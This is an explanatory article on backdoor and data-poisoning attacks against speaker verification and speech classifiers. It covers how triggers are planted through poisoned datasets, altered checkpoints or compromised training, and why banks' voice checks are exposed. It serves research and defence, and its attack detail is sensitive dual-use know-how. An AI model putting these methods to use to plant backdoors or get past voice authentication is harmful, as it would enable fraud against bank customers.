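# Backdoor attacks on speaker verification and speech classification systems

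## How do these systems recognise a voice or a command, and what is a backdoor in one?

Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is the person they claim to be. A caller gives a name and speaks a sentence, and the system accepts or refuses them. Speech classification is a wider family of tasks in which a system sorts a recording into one of several fixed categories. Both use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the network on large collections of recorded speech. A backdoor is a rule hidden in the weights that changes the network's output when a recording contains a particular sound or property of speech, called the trigger. The output is normal when the trigger is absent.

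*SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that compares general speech models across ten tasks, gives definitions that most of the field shares. Speaker identification means deciding which person from a fixed list is speaking. Keyword spotting means classifying a short recording as one of a fixed set of spoken commands; the usual test collection has ten command words, a class for silence and a class for anything else. Emotion recognition in *SUPERB* means classifying an utterance as neutral, happy, sad or angry. Speaker verification differs from all of these because it may have to recognise people who are absent from the training data, and this difference matters a good deal to an attacker.

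### From sound to embedding

A microphone records sound as a waveform, a long list of numbers that track air pressure over time. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate in speech research, three seconds of speech produce 48,000 numbers. Few of these numbers mean anything on their own, so most systems first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch at each moment.

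*Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google converted speech into input for its speaker verification model. The system cut the signal into 25-millisecond frames, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measured each frame's energy in 40 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which divides low frequencies more finely than high ones, roughly as human hearing does. A logarithm then compresses the range between loud and soft. Three seconds of speech become a grid of about 300 columns, one per frame, and 40 rows, one per band.

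Such a grid is effectively an image. *SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that speech classifiers often share network designs and training methods with image classifiers, and considers the two equally vulnerable to backdoors. An attack that began with images of handwritten digits is therefore relevant to voice systems.

The next step turns the grid into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the recording, so that similar voices lie close together. *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to do this. A network called the backbone takes the spectrogram and produces a row of features for each short stretch of time. A pooling step then combines these rows into one, commonly by taking their mean and standard deviation, so that a recording of any length yields a summary of the same size. A last layer maps the summary to the embedding, which in *FineSpeaker*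 has 192 numbers. No single number has an assigned meaning, and the embedding doesn't capture the voice alone. When there is only a second or two of speech, the words spoken and the acoustics of the room also affect it.

Some models take the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram and compute their own features from it. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which do this every 20 milliseconds, are two widely used pre-trained speech encoders, general models that turn audio into embeddings for many later tasks. Their makers train them on unlabelled speech, in HuBERT's case by hiding stretches of audio and having the model predict which category of sound belongs in the gap. A developer then adds a head, the small task-specific part trained on top of an encoder. Yang and colleagues keep the encoder's weights frozen in their experiments, and for keyword spotting, speaker identification and emotion recognition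 the head is only an average over time followed by a single linear layer.

### Two designs

A classifier computes a score for each label used in its training and returns the label with the highest score. Training raises the score of the correct label on each example. Adding a label later requires further training. A speaker-identification model built for 251 people will return one of those 251 for any recording, even of a stranger or a barking dog, unless its designers add a way to reject inputs.

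This is no use to a bank that signs up new customers every day. A verifier therefore works in three stages, which *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls training, enrolling and inference.

In the first stage, the developer trains an encoder on a large set of speakers, who need not include any of the eventual users. One common method is to train it as a speaker classifier, then remove the layer that produces the labels and keep the embeddings beneath it. Wan and colleagues instead trained directly on distances between embeddings. At each step they took ten recordings from each of 64 speakers, averaged each speaker's embeddings, and adjusted the weights to move every recording towards its own speaker's average and away from the others. Google's training set held about 18,000 speakers, and the team tested the result on another 1,000. Keeping training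 and test speakers separate is standard practice. *Short-Segment Speaker Verification with Pre-trained Models and Multi-Resolution Encoder* (2025) describes training on 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a public collection of celebrity speech, none of whom appear in the test set.

Enrolment is the step in which a user records samples that become the stored voiceprint. The encoder's weights do not change. If the user records n samples x₁ to xₙ, and f(x) stands for the embedding of a recording x, the voiceprint v is simply their average:

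v = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

To verify a speaker, the system computes the embedding of the new recording and accepts the speaker if the embedding's similarity to v exceeds a threshold T. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

As a toy example, suppose that each embedding has two numbers and that Anna enrols with two recordings, whose embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Her voiceprint is their average, (0.9, 0.3). Let the threshold be 0.75, the value that *MasterKey* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used in its experiments on attacking verifiers.

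- A first caller claims to be Anna, and the embedding of the call is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.78. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, 0.949 and 1, gives a similarity of 0.82. The system accepts.
- A second caller makes the same claim with an embedding of (0.28, 0.96). The sum is 0.54 and the similarity 0.57. The system refuses.

A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so the system accepts any sound as Anna if its embedding points within 41 degrees of her voiceprint. The sound does not have to be Anna's voice, or even a human voice. The system's security therefore depends on the encoder mapping only Anna's speech into that region.

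### Error rates

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the first caller really was Anna, a stricter threshold of 0.85 would have turned her away, which is a false rejection. If the second was an impostor, a laxer threshold of 0.55 would have let him in, which is a false acceptance. Researchers summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) uses this standard definition. A lower rate is better, and a rate of 1% means that, at that threshold, the system rejects ten of every thousand genuine attempts and accepts ten of every thousand false ones.

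Verifiers have improved greatly by this measure. On the standard test drawn from VoxCeleb1, a collection of YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities, *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports 8.8% for an older statistical method and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN, a neural encoder that appears throughout the literature on attacks. The figure depends on audio quality, though. *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025) reports 0.86% for ECAPA-TDNN on clean audio and 10.29% on the same test after a codec compressed the recordings to 1.5 kilobits per second.

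A more serious limitation is that the impostors in these tests are other celebrities speaking naturally, without trying to pass as anyone else. A low equal error rate is evidence that the encoder can tell ordinary voices apart, but it does not measure how well the system resists someone trying to defeat it.

Zhai and colleagues use "equal error rate" in a slightly different sense, to mean the average of the two error rates at the threshold that minimises their sum. Their figures are useful for comparing their own models, but less useful for comparing those models with anyone else's.

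### How altered data plants a backdoor

The basic method comes from image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started with a network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers copied a random part of the training images, added a few bright pixels to one corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label of their choosing, and trained the network on the mixture. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The trained networks failed to give the chosen false label to at most 0.09% of marked digits. On unmarked digits, their error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on unmarked images. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set.

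Their second experiment used photographs of American road signs, with a sticker as the trigger. The altered networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Why does so crude a method succeed? Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers lie from the labels it was given. Write ℓ for the loss on one example, f(x) now for the model's prediction on input x, y for the correct label, T(x) for the input with the trigger added and t for the attacker's label. Over a poisoned training set the total splits into two parts:

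total loss = sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over the untouched examples + sum of ℓ(f(T(x)), t) over the altered ones

The first part is ordinary training, and the second rewards the model for answering t whenever the trigger appears. In a data-poisoning attack, the altered examples add the second part when the victim runs a normal training program, so nobody has to write it down. An attacker who trains the model and then publishes it has more control. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, give the part for triggered inputs an explicit weight to balance the backdoor's strength against performance on ordinary audio.

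The two parts hardly conflict. Because the trigger is missing from ordinary inputs, a model can use some of its capacity to detect the trigger without disturbing the rest of its work. Gu and colleagues found direct signs of this in the digit network, where some first-layer filters responded specifically to the marked corner, and in the road-sign network, where groups of units near the output became active only when the sticker was in view.

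Routine testing misses the backdoor because developers check a new model on held-out examples, which do not contain the trigger. In the road-sign case, however, the backdoor had a clearer effect on one class than on the average. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately, and had a model without the backdoor to compare with, would have had reason to be suspicious.

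The method also works on speech classifiers with little change. In *GDBack*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked models that identify which of 251 people is speaking. They altered some of the training recordings while largely preserving how the speech sounds, relabelled them all as one target speaker, and did not change the training process. They repeated this with two public speech collections and three kinds of model. In all six combinations, more than 94% of altered recordings from other speakers were identified as the target, with a mean of 97%, while accuracy on unaltered speech stayed close to that of clean models.

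Studies of these attacks often report two measures. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, and it serves as a rough measure of the attacker's effort and risk of discovery. The attack success rate is the share of triggered attempts that give the attacker's intended result. This is straightforward to count for a classifier, but for a verifier it depends on how the experimenters define an attempt and a success. Zhai and colleagues play several different triggers and record a success if any of them passes, whereas Guo and colleagues play a single trigger and record a success if its similarity to the enrolled speaker exceeds 0.75.

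An attack success rate also needs a baseline, because a sound may pass verification without any backdoor. The backdoor's effect is the increase over the clean model's rate. Guo and colleagues' trigger passed verification for 64.1% of enrolled speakers on an ECAPA model they had not yet poisoned, and for none on three other clean models. Encoders spread their embeddings differently, so a fixed threshold of 0.75 is strict for one and loose for another.

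### Targeted and untargeted backdoors

Most of the attacks described so far are targeted, meaning the attacker picks the exact output that the trigger should produce. An untargeted backdoor only makes the output wrong. Gu and colleagues built one by giving random incorrect labels to signs with stickers, and the network's accuracy on those signs dropped to 1.3%.

A targeted backdoor in a voice system could let a stranger in as a chosen person, or turn one spoken command into another. An untargeted one makes the system fail on a command or reject the rightful user. Which kind an attacker can use depends partly on what they know about the victim's system. Yun and colleagues consider an attacker who plants a backdoor in a general speech encoder and publishes it, without knowing whether the people who download it will build a keyword spotter, a verifier or a transcription service. These systems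 have different sets of outputs, so no single target label makes sense for all of them. They conclude that the realistic aim for such an attacker is to degrade whatever the victim builds.

### What a backdoor is not

Voice systems face several attacks besides backdoors, and the press tends to treat them as the same thing. Guo and colleagues list the main ones. In a replay attack, the attacker records the victim and plays the recording back. Voice cloning produces new sentences in the victim's voice, either by synthesising them or by converting another person's speech. Adversarial noise is a small disturbance to a recording, calculated to change the model's decision.

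In all of these attacks, the attacker manipulates only the input sound and leaves the model unchanged. A backdoor attack has an earlier stage in which the attacker changes the model. Replay and cloning require samples of the victim's voice. Adversarial noise exploits existing weaknesses in the model, so the attacker must search for a disturbance that works. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger in advance and uses the training process to create a matching weakness. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if such bugs are fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and respond differently when they are present.

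A backdoor also differs from cruder forms of data poisoning, which aim to spoil a model's performance generally. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) distinguishes them by accuracy on clean inputs, which a backdoor attacker tries to preserve. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier poisoning attack that made a model misclassify one category 99% of the time by corrupting 10% of the data. They thought such a model would probably never be used, because an ordinary validation test would expose it.

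### The missing label

The *BadNets* method assumes that the attacker can name a target label for the trigger to produce, which is t in the second part of the loss above. In a keyword spotter, t is a command on the list, and in a system that identifies speakers from a fixed set, t is one of those speakers. All of these labels exist when training begins.

With a verifier, by contrast, Zhai and colleagues observe that the person who enrols need not correspond to any label in the training data. The attacker they consider also knows nothing about the enrolment. In the toy example, the attacker would have to arrange during training for the trigger to land within 41 degrees of Anna's voiceprint, which does not yet exist because Anna has recorded nothing.

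One way round this is to tie the trigger to the training speaker who sounds most like the enrolled victim. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 90% with this method when the two voices are very similar, but the attacker must already have some idea of the victim's voice. Tying one trigger to every training speaker at once, in the hope of covering whoever enrols later, conflicts with the training objective, which pushes different speakers' embeddings apart while the trigger would have to stay close to all of them.

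## Why would an attacker target voice identity checks and speech classifiers?

A trigger that passes as any enrolled speaker would be most useful against a service that gives people access to their accounts by telephone. In the attack that Guo and colleagues imagine, the attacker gives a real customer's name and plays the trigger when the system asks for a voice sample. Once in, the attacker could check the balance, change the password, or replace the customer's address and contact details. Changing the phone number may be the most useful step, because the bank would then send later warnings and confirmation codes to the attacker.

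What the caller can do next depends on the organisation's other checks. HSBC's *Voice ID* lets a customer use telephone banking without a security number, so the voice check is the main safeguard. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* (2014) allowed for PINs on higher-risk transactions, which would limit an impostor to what the voice check alone allows. The attacker might also gain a lasting advantage. American Express' *Experience the Convenience and Security of Voice ID* describes a system that keeps refining a customer's voiceprint with recordings of later calls. If the system used an impostor's accepted call without anyone noticing, the company would be storing audio from the attack as the customer's voice.

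Research papers often use a bank login to explain why backdoors matter, but their experiments don't always test one. In *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the threat with an outsider who uses a trigger to pass a bank's voice check. Their experiments measured how often altered recordings received the label of one chosen speaker from the training data. The rate was about 95% or higher on all four models they attacked. This task is speaker identification, whereas a bank's verifier has no such label for an attacker to target. The researchers note that most backdoor studies of speaker recognition test this easier case.

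### Gains outside the bank

Google Assistant, Siri and WeChat also match voices before offering personal services, as Guo and colleagues point out. A backdoor in one of these would let an attacker give commands to someone else's device, but the attacker would have to be close enough to play the trigger and would gain only one device at a time. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* lists other uses, including contactless entry to buildings and patient check-in. An attacker who wants to enter a building may need to fool the check only once.

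An attacker might target speaker identification for a different reason, to falsify the record of a meeting. In mid-2026 Microsoft (2026) was rolling out quick voice enrolment in its Teams meeting software, with the feature on by default, partly so that transcripts and summaries could name the right speaker. A backdoor in such a system could attribute one person's words to another.

What an attacker gains by making a keyword spotter misclassify a command depends on what the command controls. Mistaking "off" for "on" is a hazard if the command controls a machine, but only a nuisance if it controls a lamp. An untargeted backdoor in a speaker verifier would lock out the rightful user and force the organisation to use another check.

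Another attractive target is the separate detector that many voice services use to protect a verifier by labeling incoming audio as genuine or fake. Amazon's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* documentation, for example, describes a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that a caller's voice is not authentic, which AWS computed alongside the speaker match. A detector like this has a fixed set of labels, so the missing-label problem does not arise. An attacker who trained it to label audio "genuine" whenever a trigger was present could get an ordinary cloned voice past it and use that voice against the verifier.

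### Who still checks voices in 2026?

Guo and colleagues listed five banks that used voice identification in 2023: HSBC, Chase, First Horizon, Eastern Bank and Navy Federal Credit Union. They also named the telephone company Verizon and Amazon's cloud service. By the summer of 2026, at least two of the banks still offered it. HSBC was registering new telephone customers, and Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* described a service that was open to most customers and created the voiceprint during an ordinary call. Whether the other three banks and Verizon still used voice identification is unconfirmed.

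Several institutions not on the list also offered voice checks. USAA invites customers to opt in through its *Voice ID FAQ*, Fidelity representatives offer enrolment during calls, and Wells Fargo's *Voice Verification* covers callers to its military banking centre. HSBC UK (2021) reported more than 2.8 million active users and credited the system with stopping almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. The fraud figure is the bank's own estimate and can only cover attempts it noticed.

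Chase and Fidelity both tell customers that a stored voiceprint works only with the company's own system. This restriction helps protect against thieves who copy the database, but not against a universal backdoor, which an attacker can use without ever seeing a voiceprint.

The large technology companies have been less committed to voice identity checks than the banks. Amazon launched its call-centre product, Voice ID, in 2021, closed it to new customers on May 20, 2025 and scheduled support to end on May 20, 2026. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) gave no reason beyond "careful consideration" and suggested a product from the specialist firm Pindrop or one-time codes sent by text message as replacements. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Google removed its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025.

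Outsiders have offered explanations for Amazon's exit, none of which Amazon has confirmed. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the consultant Simon Marchand said the company lacked expertise and had invested too little. Matt Smallman, another consultant, told Mitchell that Amazon and Google had sold cheap products without the fraud watchlists or synthetic-speech detection that leading banks need. He argued that as synthetic speech became harder to detect, the growing risk to their reputations made it easier to leave. His account of the product isn't quite right, because Voice ID had a spoofing score, and AWS's *Amazon Connect Voice ID speaker, watchlist, and fraudster management APIs* documents tools for registering known fraudsters. He may have meant that these features fell short of what banks wanted, but the documentation isn't enough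 to tell whether they did.

Microsoft retired the speaker recognition service in its Azure cloud on September 30, 2025, without giving a reason. It had already stopped accepting registrations for the service, according to Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*. The service was not designed to tell a live speaker from a recording or an imitation, which was a serious gap for any customer that relied on it alone.

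Microsoft also owns Nuance Gatekeeper, which held 80–90% of the call-centre market when Microsoft bought its maker in 2022. Mitchell found no end date for it in August 2025. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* says support ends in December 2025 for the hosted version and June 2026 for the rest, but Resemble AI is competing for Gatekeeper's customers. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced voice checks for callers in its Dynamics 365 Contact Center, with general availability planned for September 15. The new product can combine voice checks with one-time passwords and security questions.

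When one company's product serves most of the market, a backdoor in its model could in principle reach many banks at once. But a bank that changes supplier discards the old encoder along with any backdoor in it. AWS told its customers that callers would have to enrol again with Pindrop, as one would expect if a voiceprint works only with the encoder that produced it. However, Biometric Update reported that customers could transfer their reference data.

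### Why not simply clone the voice?

Commercial software can now clone a voice without access to a bank's system, which makes cloning an easier way to get past a voice check than corrupting the model.

The ABA Banking Journal, a magazine of the American Bankers Association, describes a University of Waterloo study in which deepfake voices got past commercial voice checks, including Amazon's and Nuance's, within six attempts. That figure isn't the share of accounts an attacker could access, and Amazon's product has since closed. Mitchell recounts that in 2024 OpenAI advised businesses to phase out voice-based authentication before it released its own voice-cloning tool.

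An attacker can sometimes fool a voice identity check without any software. In 2017, a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into his HSBC account by telephone by imitating his voice (Biometric Update, *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*). HSBC replied that twins have similar voiceprints and said it would look at making the system more sensitive.

Figures for voice fraud as a whole are harder to interpret. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, put the growth of voice fraud in banking at roughly 30% in 2025, after synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024. Both work for a company that sells fraud detection, and their figures don't separate calls that fool a verifier from calls that fool a person. Their leading example is a call that fooled a person, an employee who sent $25 million after hearing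 what sounded like the company's finance chief. Mitchell considers scams on vulnerable people the largest danger from synthetic speech. A backdoor doesn't help with either kind of fraud, because both deceive a person rather than a speech model.

The two methods make different demands on the attacker.

| | Voice cloning | Universal backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of each victim | Needed | Not needed |
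| Influence over the model's training | Not needed | Needed, and the rule must reach the working system |
| Work for each further account | A new recording, a new clone, the victim's details and a call | The victim's details and a call |
| Exposure to synthetic-speech detectors | Direct | Depends on the trigger |
| Effect of replacing the encoder | The clone may still work | The backdoor is gone |

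Most of the work in a backdoor attack comes at the start, when the attacker has to prepare altered data or an altered model and get a provider to use it. The next section describes how. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker is notified when someone downloads the poisoned material. But a download doesn't show that the backdoor works in a bank's verifier. To find out, the attacker might have to try the trigger on real accounts, and each failed call risks attracting attention.

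A rough calculation shows when the initial expense would pay off. Let F be the cost of one attempt to plant a backdoor and q the chance that it reaches a working verifier. The attacker must then spend F/q on average to get one foothold. Let c be the cost of finding a recording of one victim and cloning the voice. If both methods pass the check equally often, the backdoor becomes cheaper once the number of accounts n satisfies

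n > F / (q × c)

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $10,000, q is one in ten and c is $20. The backdoor then pays off beyond 5,000 accounts, or beyond 50,000 if cloning falls to $2 a victim. The argument that cheap cloning makes backdoors unnecessary is therefore strong for a thief interested in a few wealthy customers. Someone who already has influence over a provider's data faces a much smaller F and may also have other options. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack without a trigger, in which the attacker replaces one customer's genuine recordings with other speech so that the retrained system admits the wrong person to that account.

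Cloning a voice also requires recordings of it. Guo and colleagues stress that some people keep their voices off the public internet, so c may be very high for those victims. A universal trigger would work as well on them as on anyone else, provided the attacker knew enough about them to claim their identity.

The main reason an attacker might prefer a backdoor, even though voice cloning is cheap, is that cloned speech may be detected. CCU, a credit union, tells its customers that its voice check can recognise synthetic speech and recordings played into the phone. Such detectors look for traces of synthesis or playback. A backdoor's trigger can be a sound or a property of speech that occurs in live human audio, so an attacker could in principle activate it while speaking naturally and leave no such traces.

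This reply is weaker for triggers that the attacker prepares in advance and plays over the phone, as in Guo and colleagues' scenario. Such a trigger is a recording, so a playback detector has some chance of catching it. The reply also depends on detectors stopping clones in practice, and Goldstein and Sattar report that many lose accuracy on real calls, where background noise, compression and distortion degrade the audio. An attacker whose clone already gets through has little reason to plant a backdoor, so better clone detection would make backdoors more attractive.

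Some attackers could avoid the voice check. CCU lets customers use a password or security questions instead, and Chase does the same for people who don't want Voice ID. If an enrolled customer can still choose the older methods, a thief who has bought that customer's personal details may not need a cloned voice or a backdoor trigger.

### Has anyone found a backdoor in a working speech system?

There is no known case of a backdoor in a deployed speech system. The failures on record, such as those involving the BBC reporter's twin and the Waterloo deepfakes, occurred in models that nobody is known to have tampered with. The evidence for backdoors comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own copies of models and then attacked them.

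The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. Routine accuracy tests don't reveal one, and the bank's system logs a successful triggered call like any other accepted call. If the customer later reports a theft, the bank's investigators would probably suspect a voice clone or a stolen password before the encoder. Outsiders have few ways to check. In *DRN 6253088*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision on a complaint against the British bank Halifax, the ombudsman thought it reasonable for the bank to decline to discuss its security systems with customers.

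The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against a large campaign than against a few careful intrusions or an unused backdoor, which would leave much less to find. If thousands of accounts had been emptied, somebody would probably have noticed the thousands of complaints, or the same sound recurring in the bank's call recordings if the attacker had played the same trigger each time.

The absence of cases also does not show that deployed systems would resist an attack. Criminals may have ignored backdoors because voice cloning and deception already pay well, in which case nobody has tested these systems' defences.

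## How are these services built from public models, and where can a backdoor enter?

An attacker without inside access can reach a voice service through the models and data its builders download. Much of this material is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model or a dataset. Cai and colleagues point out that a good speaker recognition model takes a lot of recordings and computing power, so small firms and individual developers save money by using outside models, shared datasets and rented training platforms. Even a provider with plenty of recordings may want more. Guo and colleagues give the example of a provider that needs outside data to serve customers of different ages and accents.

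Popular speech models can have hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads. An April 2025 listing on Hugging Face showed 1.83 million downloads for the ECAPA-TDNN encoder published by SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit. Microsoft's *WavLM-Large*, a pre-trained speech encoder, had 484,096 downloads in a month in the summer of 2026. In June 2026, the security firm Endor Labs' page *openai whisper large v3* listed about 4.4 million downloads for the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. These figures don't measure the number of working services, because one automated system can download the same model thousands of times.

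### Four ways to build a service

The quickest way to build a speaker verification service is to use a downloaded speaker encoder without changing its weights. In SpeechBrain's *Speaker Verification with ECAPA-TDNN embeddings on Voxceleb*, a few lines of code load the model, compare two recordings and return 1 for the same speaker or 0 for different speakers. The builder needs customers' enrolment recordings and, to choose a similarity threshold, labelled test recordings that resemble real logins. SpeechBrain tested the model on VoxCeleb1 and offers no warranty on its performance on other data. The example code in Microsoft's *WavLM-Base-Plus for Speaker Verification* uses a threshold of 0.86, with a comment that the best value depends on the dataset.

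Larger models are not reliably more accurate. The malaya-speech library offers such models ready to use, and its documentation page *Speaker Vector HuggingFace* lists equal error rates on a VoxCeleb2 test set of 6.7% for that WavLM model and 20.3% for a model three times as large from the same publisher.

Microsoft pre-trained the WavLM verifier's encoder on 94,000 hours of speech from three collections, then fine-tuned it on VoxCeleb1 with a head for telling speakers apart. A builder who uses the published model unchanged inherits any backdoor that an attacker planted in either round of training.

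A builder can also freeze a general encoder and train only a head on top of it, as *SUPERB* does. For keyword spotting, the builder needs recordings labelled with the right command, and for speaker identification, several recordings of each person the system should recognise. The method suits very large encoders because the builder doesn't have to retrain them. The large version of Whisper has 1.55 billion weights, according to Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large-v3*. Instructions for these models can be incomplete. Microsoft links to examples of speech recognition and classification with WavLM-Large, but the entry for speaker verification contains only the word "TODO".

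Fine-tuning the encoder changes its weights too, in some or all layers. The builder needs the same kinds of labelled recordings, which for a verifier means several from each of many speakers. Hugging Face's *Audio classification* shows developers how to fine-tune wav2vec 2.0 on the MInDS-14 collection to classify what a speaker wants. A similar tutorial from Keras, a machine-learning library, adapts the same encoder to spoken commands with at most two passes through the data. Hugging Face's *audio classification* reports test runs in which wav2vec 2.0 reached 98.26% accuracy at keyword spotting and HuBERT 98.19%, each after only 14 minutes on a single graphics processor.

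Finally, a builder can take a public architecture, the design of a network without its weights, and train it from scratch. Every weight then comes from the builder's own training run, which usually requires far more labelled speech. SpeechBrain publishes the code it used to train ECAPA-TDNN on the two VoxCeleb collections, so anyone with those recordings and enough computing power can repeat the training. Builders can also use an architecture for a task it wasn't designed for. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replaced the last layers of CAM++ and ERes2Net, two networks designed for speaker verification, and trained the networks to spot keywords.

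Each method leaves the builder relying on different people. A company that trains CAM++ from scratch cannot inherit a backdoor from someone else's weights, but it has to trust whoever supplied its recordings. A company that uses ECAPA-TDNN unchanged collects no training data but still depends on the data that SpeechBrain used. Freezing the encoder limits the effect of poisoned data because only the head learns from it, but any backdoor already in the encoder's weights remains.

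### A voice login from download to launch

Suppose a company wants customers to log in by speaking a sentence. Its engineers download ECAPA-TDNN and find that it rejects too many people with one regional accent. They download a public dataset of that accent, add their own recordings, rent a cloud computer and fine-tune the whole encoder. They then check the error rates, set a threshold and upload the finished model to a hosting service. Customers enrol, and the service opens.

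An attacker could have published the accent dataset months earlier, with altered recordings mixed among useful ones. Guo and colleagues describe such a plan and note that the makers of some open datasets intend them for commercial use. The attacker needs no access to the company's computers, but doesn't know what else will go into the training set or which encoder the engineers will choose.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the encoder by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. Yun and colleagues did this to public encoders without the original pre-training recordings or the extra pre-training components that model makers often keep private. It is harder to get the company to download the altered copy instead of the original.

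Copies of public models are common, which helps an attacker slightly because each copy is another place where someone could replace the file. Another Hugging Face account hosts a copy of SpeechBrain's *spkrec ecapa voxceleb* under the same model name, with the makers' citation and links. It had four downloads in a month, and nothing suggests that anyone tampered with it, but an engineer who searched by name alone could pick the wrong one. Microsoft also offers a version of WavLM through its cloud catalogue, labelled as coming from Hugging Face.

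The rented computer and the hosting service would give an attacker the most control. An intruder there could add altered recordings, change the training program, or swap the model after the engineers finish testing it. Swapping the model after launch is harder because the stored voiceprints came from the original encoder. The replacement has to give ordinary speech almost the same embeddings, or genuine customers will start to fail the check.

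Guo and colleagues say their attack reaches customers who enrolled before the poisoned fine-tuning as well as those who enrolled afterwards. It can reach the earlier group only if their old voiceprints still work with the updated encoder, or if the company kept their enrolment recordings and computes new voiceprints from them.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | What the attacker may not know | Later step that might remove the backdoor |
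|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | Some recordings, usually with their labels, in data that the company adopts | The model, the training method and the other data | Filtering the data, or retraining without that dataset |
| Poisoned checkpoint | The weights in the published copy, and the account or page that supplies it | The company's task, data and fine-tuning method | Returning to the original checkpoint, or fine-tuning the encoder on clean data |
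| Compromised training or hosting | The training run or the stored model | Perhaps nothing important | Retraining on a trusted machine with trusted data, or reinstalling a saved clean model |

Fine-tuning is the least certain of these remedies. Yun and colleagues found that extensive fine-tuning of the whole encoder could weaken their backdoor, but with considerable drawbacks. In image recognition, fine-tuning can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues altered a published model so that the trigger worked on fewer than 1% of images before the victim's fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. They did not test speech models.

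### How much access do the experiments assume?

Zhai and colleagues describe their threat model as the "most restrictive setting" for a backdoor attacker, because the attacker cannot alter the training program or the model's design and knows nothing about enrolment. But the attacker does have full access to the training set and can add, remove or change any recording. Their method uses this access to compare all the training speakers, sort them into groups of similar voices and give each group its own trigger. The publisher of the accent dataset could sort only the speakers in that dataset. The attacker in this setting therefore has less power than someone who controls the training run, but more than an outsider would have.

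Cai and colleagues come closer to the outsider's position. Their attacker can alter only the data he or she supplies, and knows nothing about the model or the training. They say this covers shared datasets, pre-trained models and outsourced training, although an attacker in the last two cases would have more control. In their experiments, however, altered recordings made up a fixed 5% of the training data, and the target was a speaker already in the collection. An outsider could not fix the percentage and would have to know of such a speaker.

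The percentage depends on the company's other data. If the company has N recordings of its own and adds M from outside, of which the attacker has altered A, then

poisoning rate = A / (N + M)

If a company trains a model on 900,000 of its own recordings and 100,000 from an outside dataset, and an attacker has altered 15% of the outside recordings, the poisoning rate is 1.5%. Even if the attacker had altered all of the outside recordings, the rate would be 10%.

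This is a problem for the attack by Guo and colleagues, which assumes that the attacker has no access to the provider's training set. The attack succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 15%, but only about half the time at 3%. The attacker in the example would have to alter 30% of the outside dataset to reach 3%, and could not reach 15% even by altering all of it. The attack is more plausible if the company fine-tunes a ready-made encoder on the outside data alone, because N is then zero and the attacker sets the rate.

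Yun and colleagues describe their assumptions as arguably the weakest possible for such an attack. That is fair regarding the attacker's knowledge, since the attacker doesn't know the victim's task or data. But the attacker has a great deal of control, because they choose the weights in the file that the victim downloads. The experiments measure what happens after a company downloads the backdoored encoder, and don't estimate how often a company would do so.

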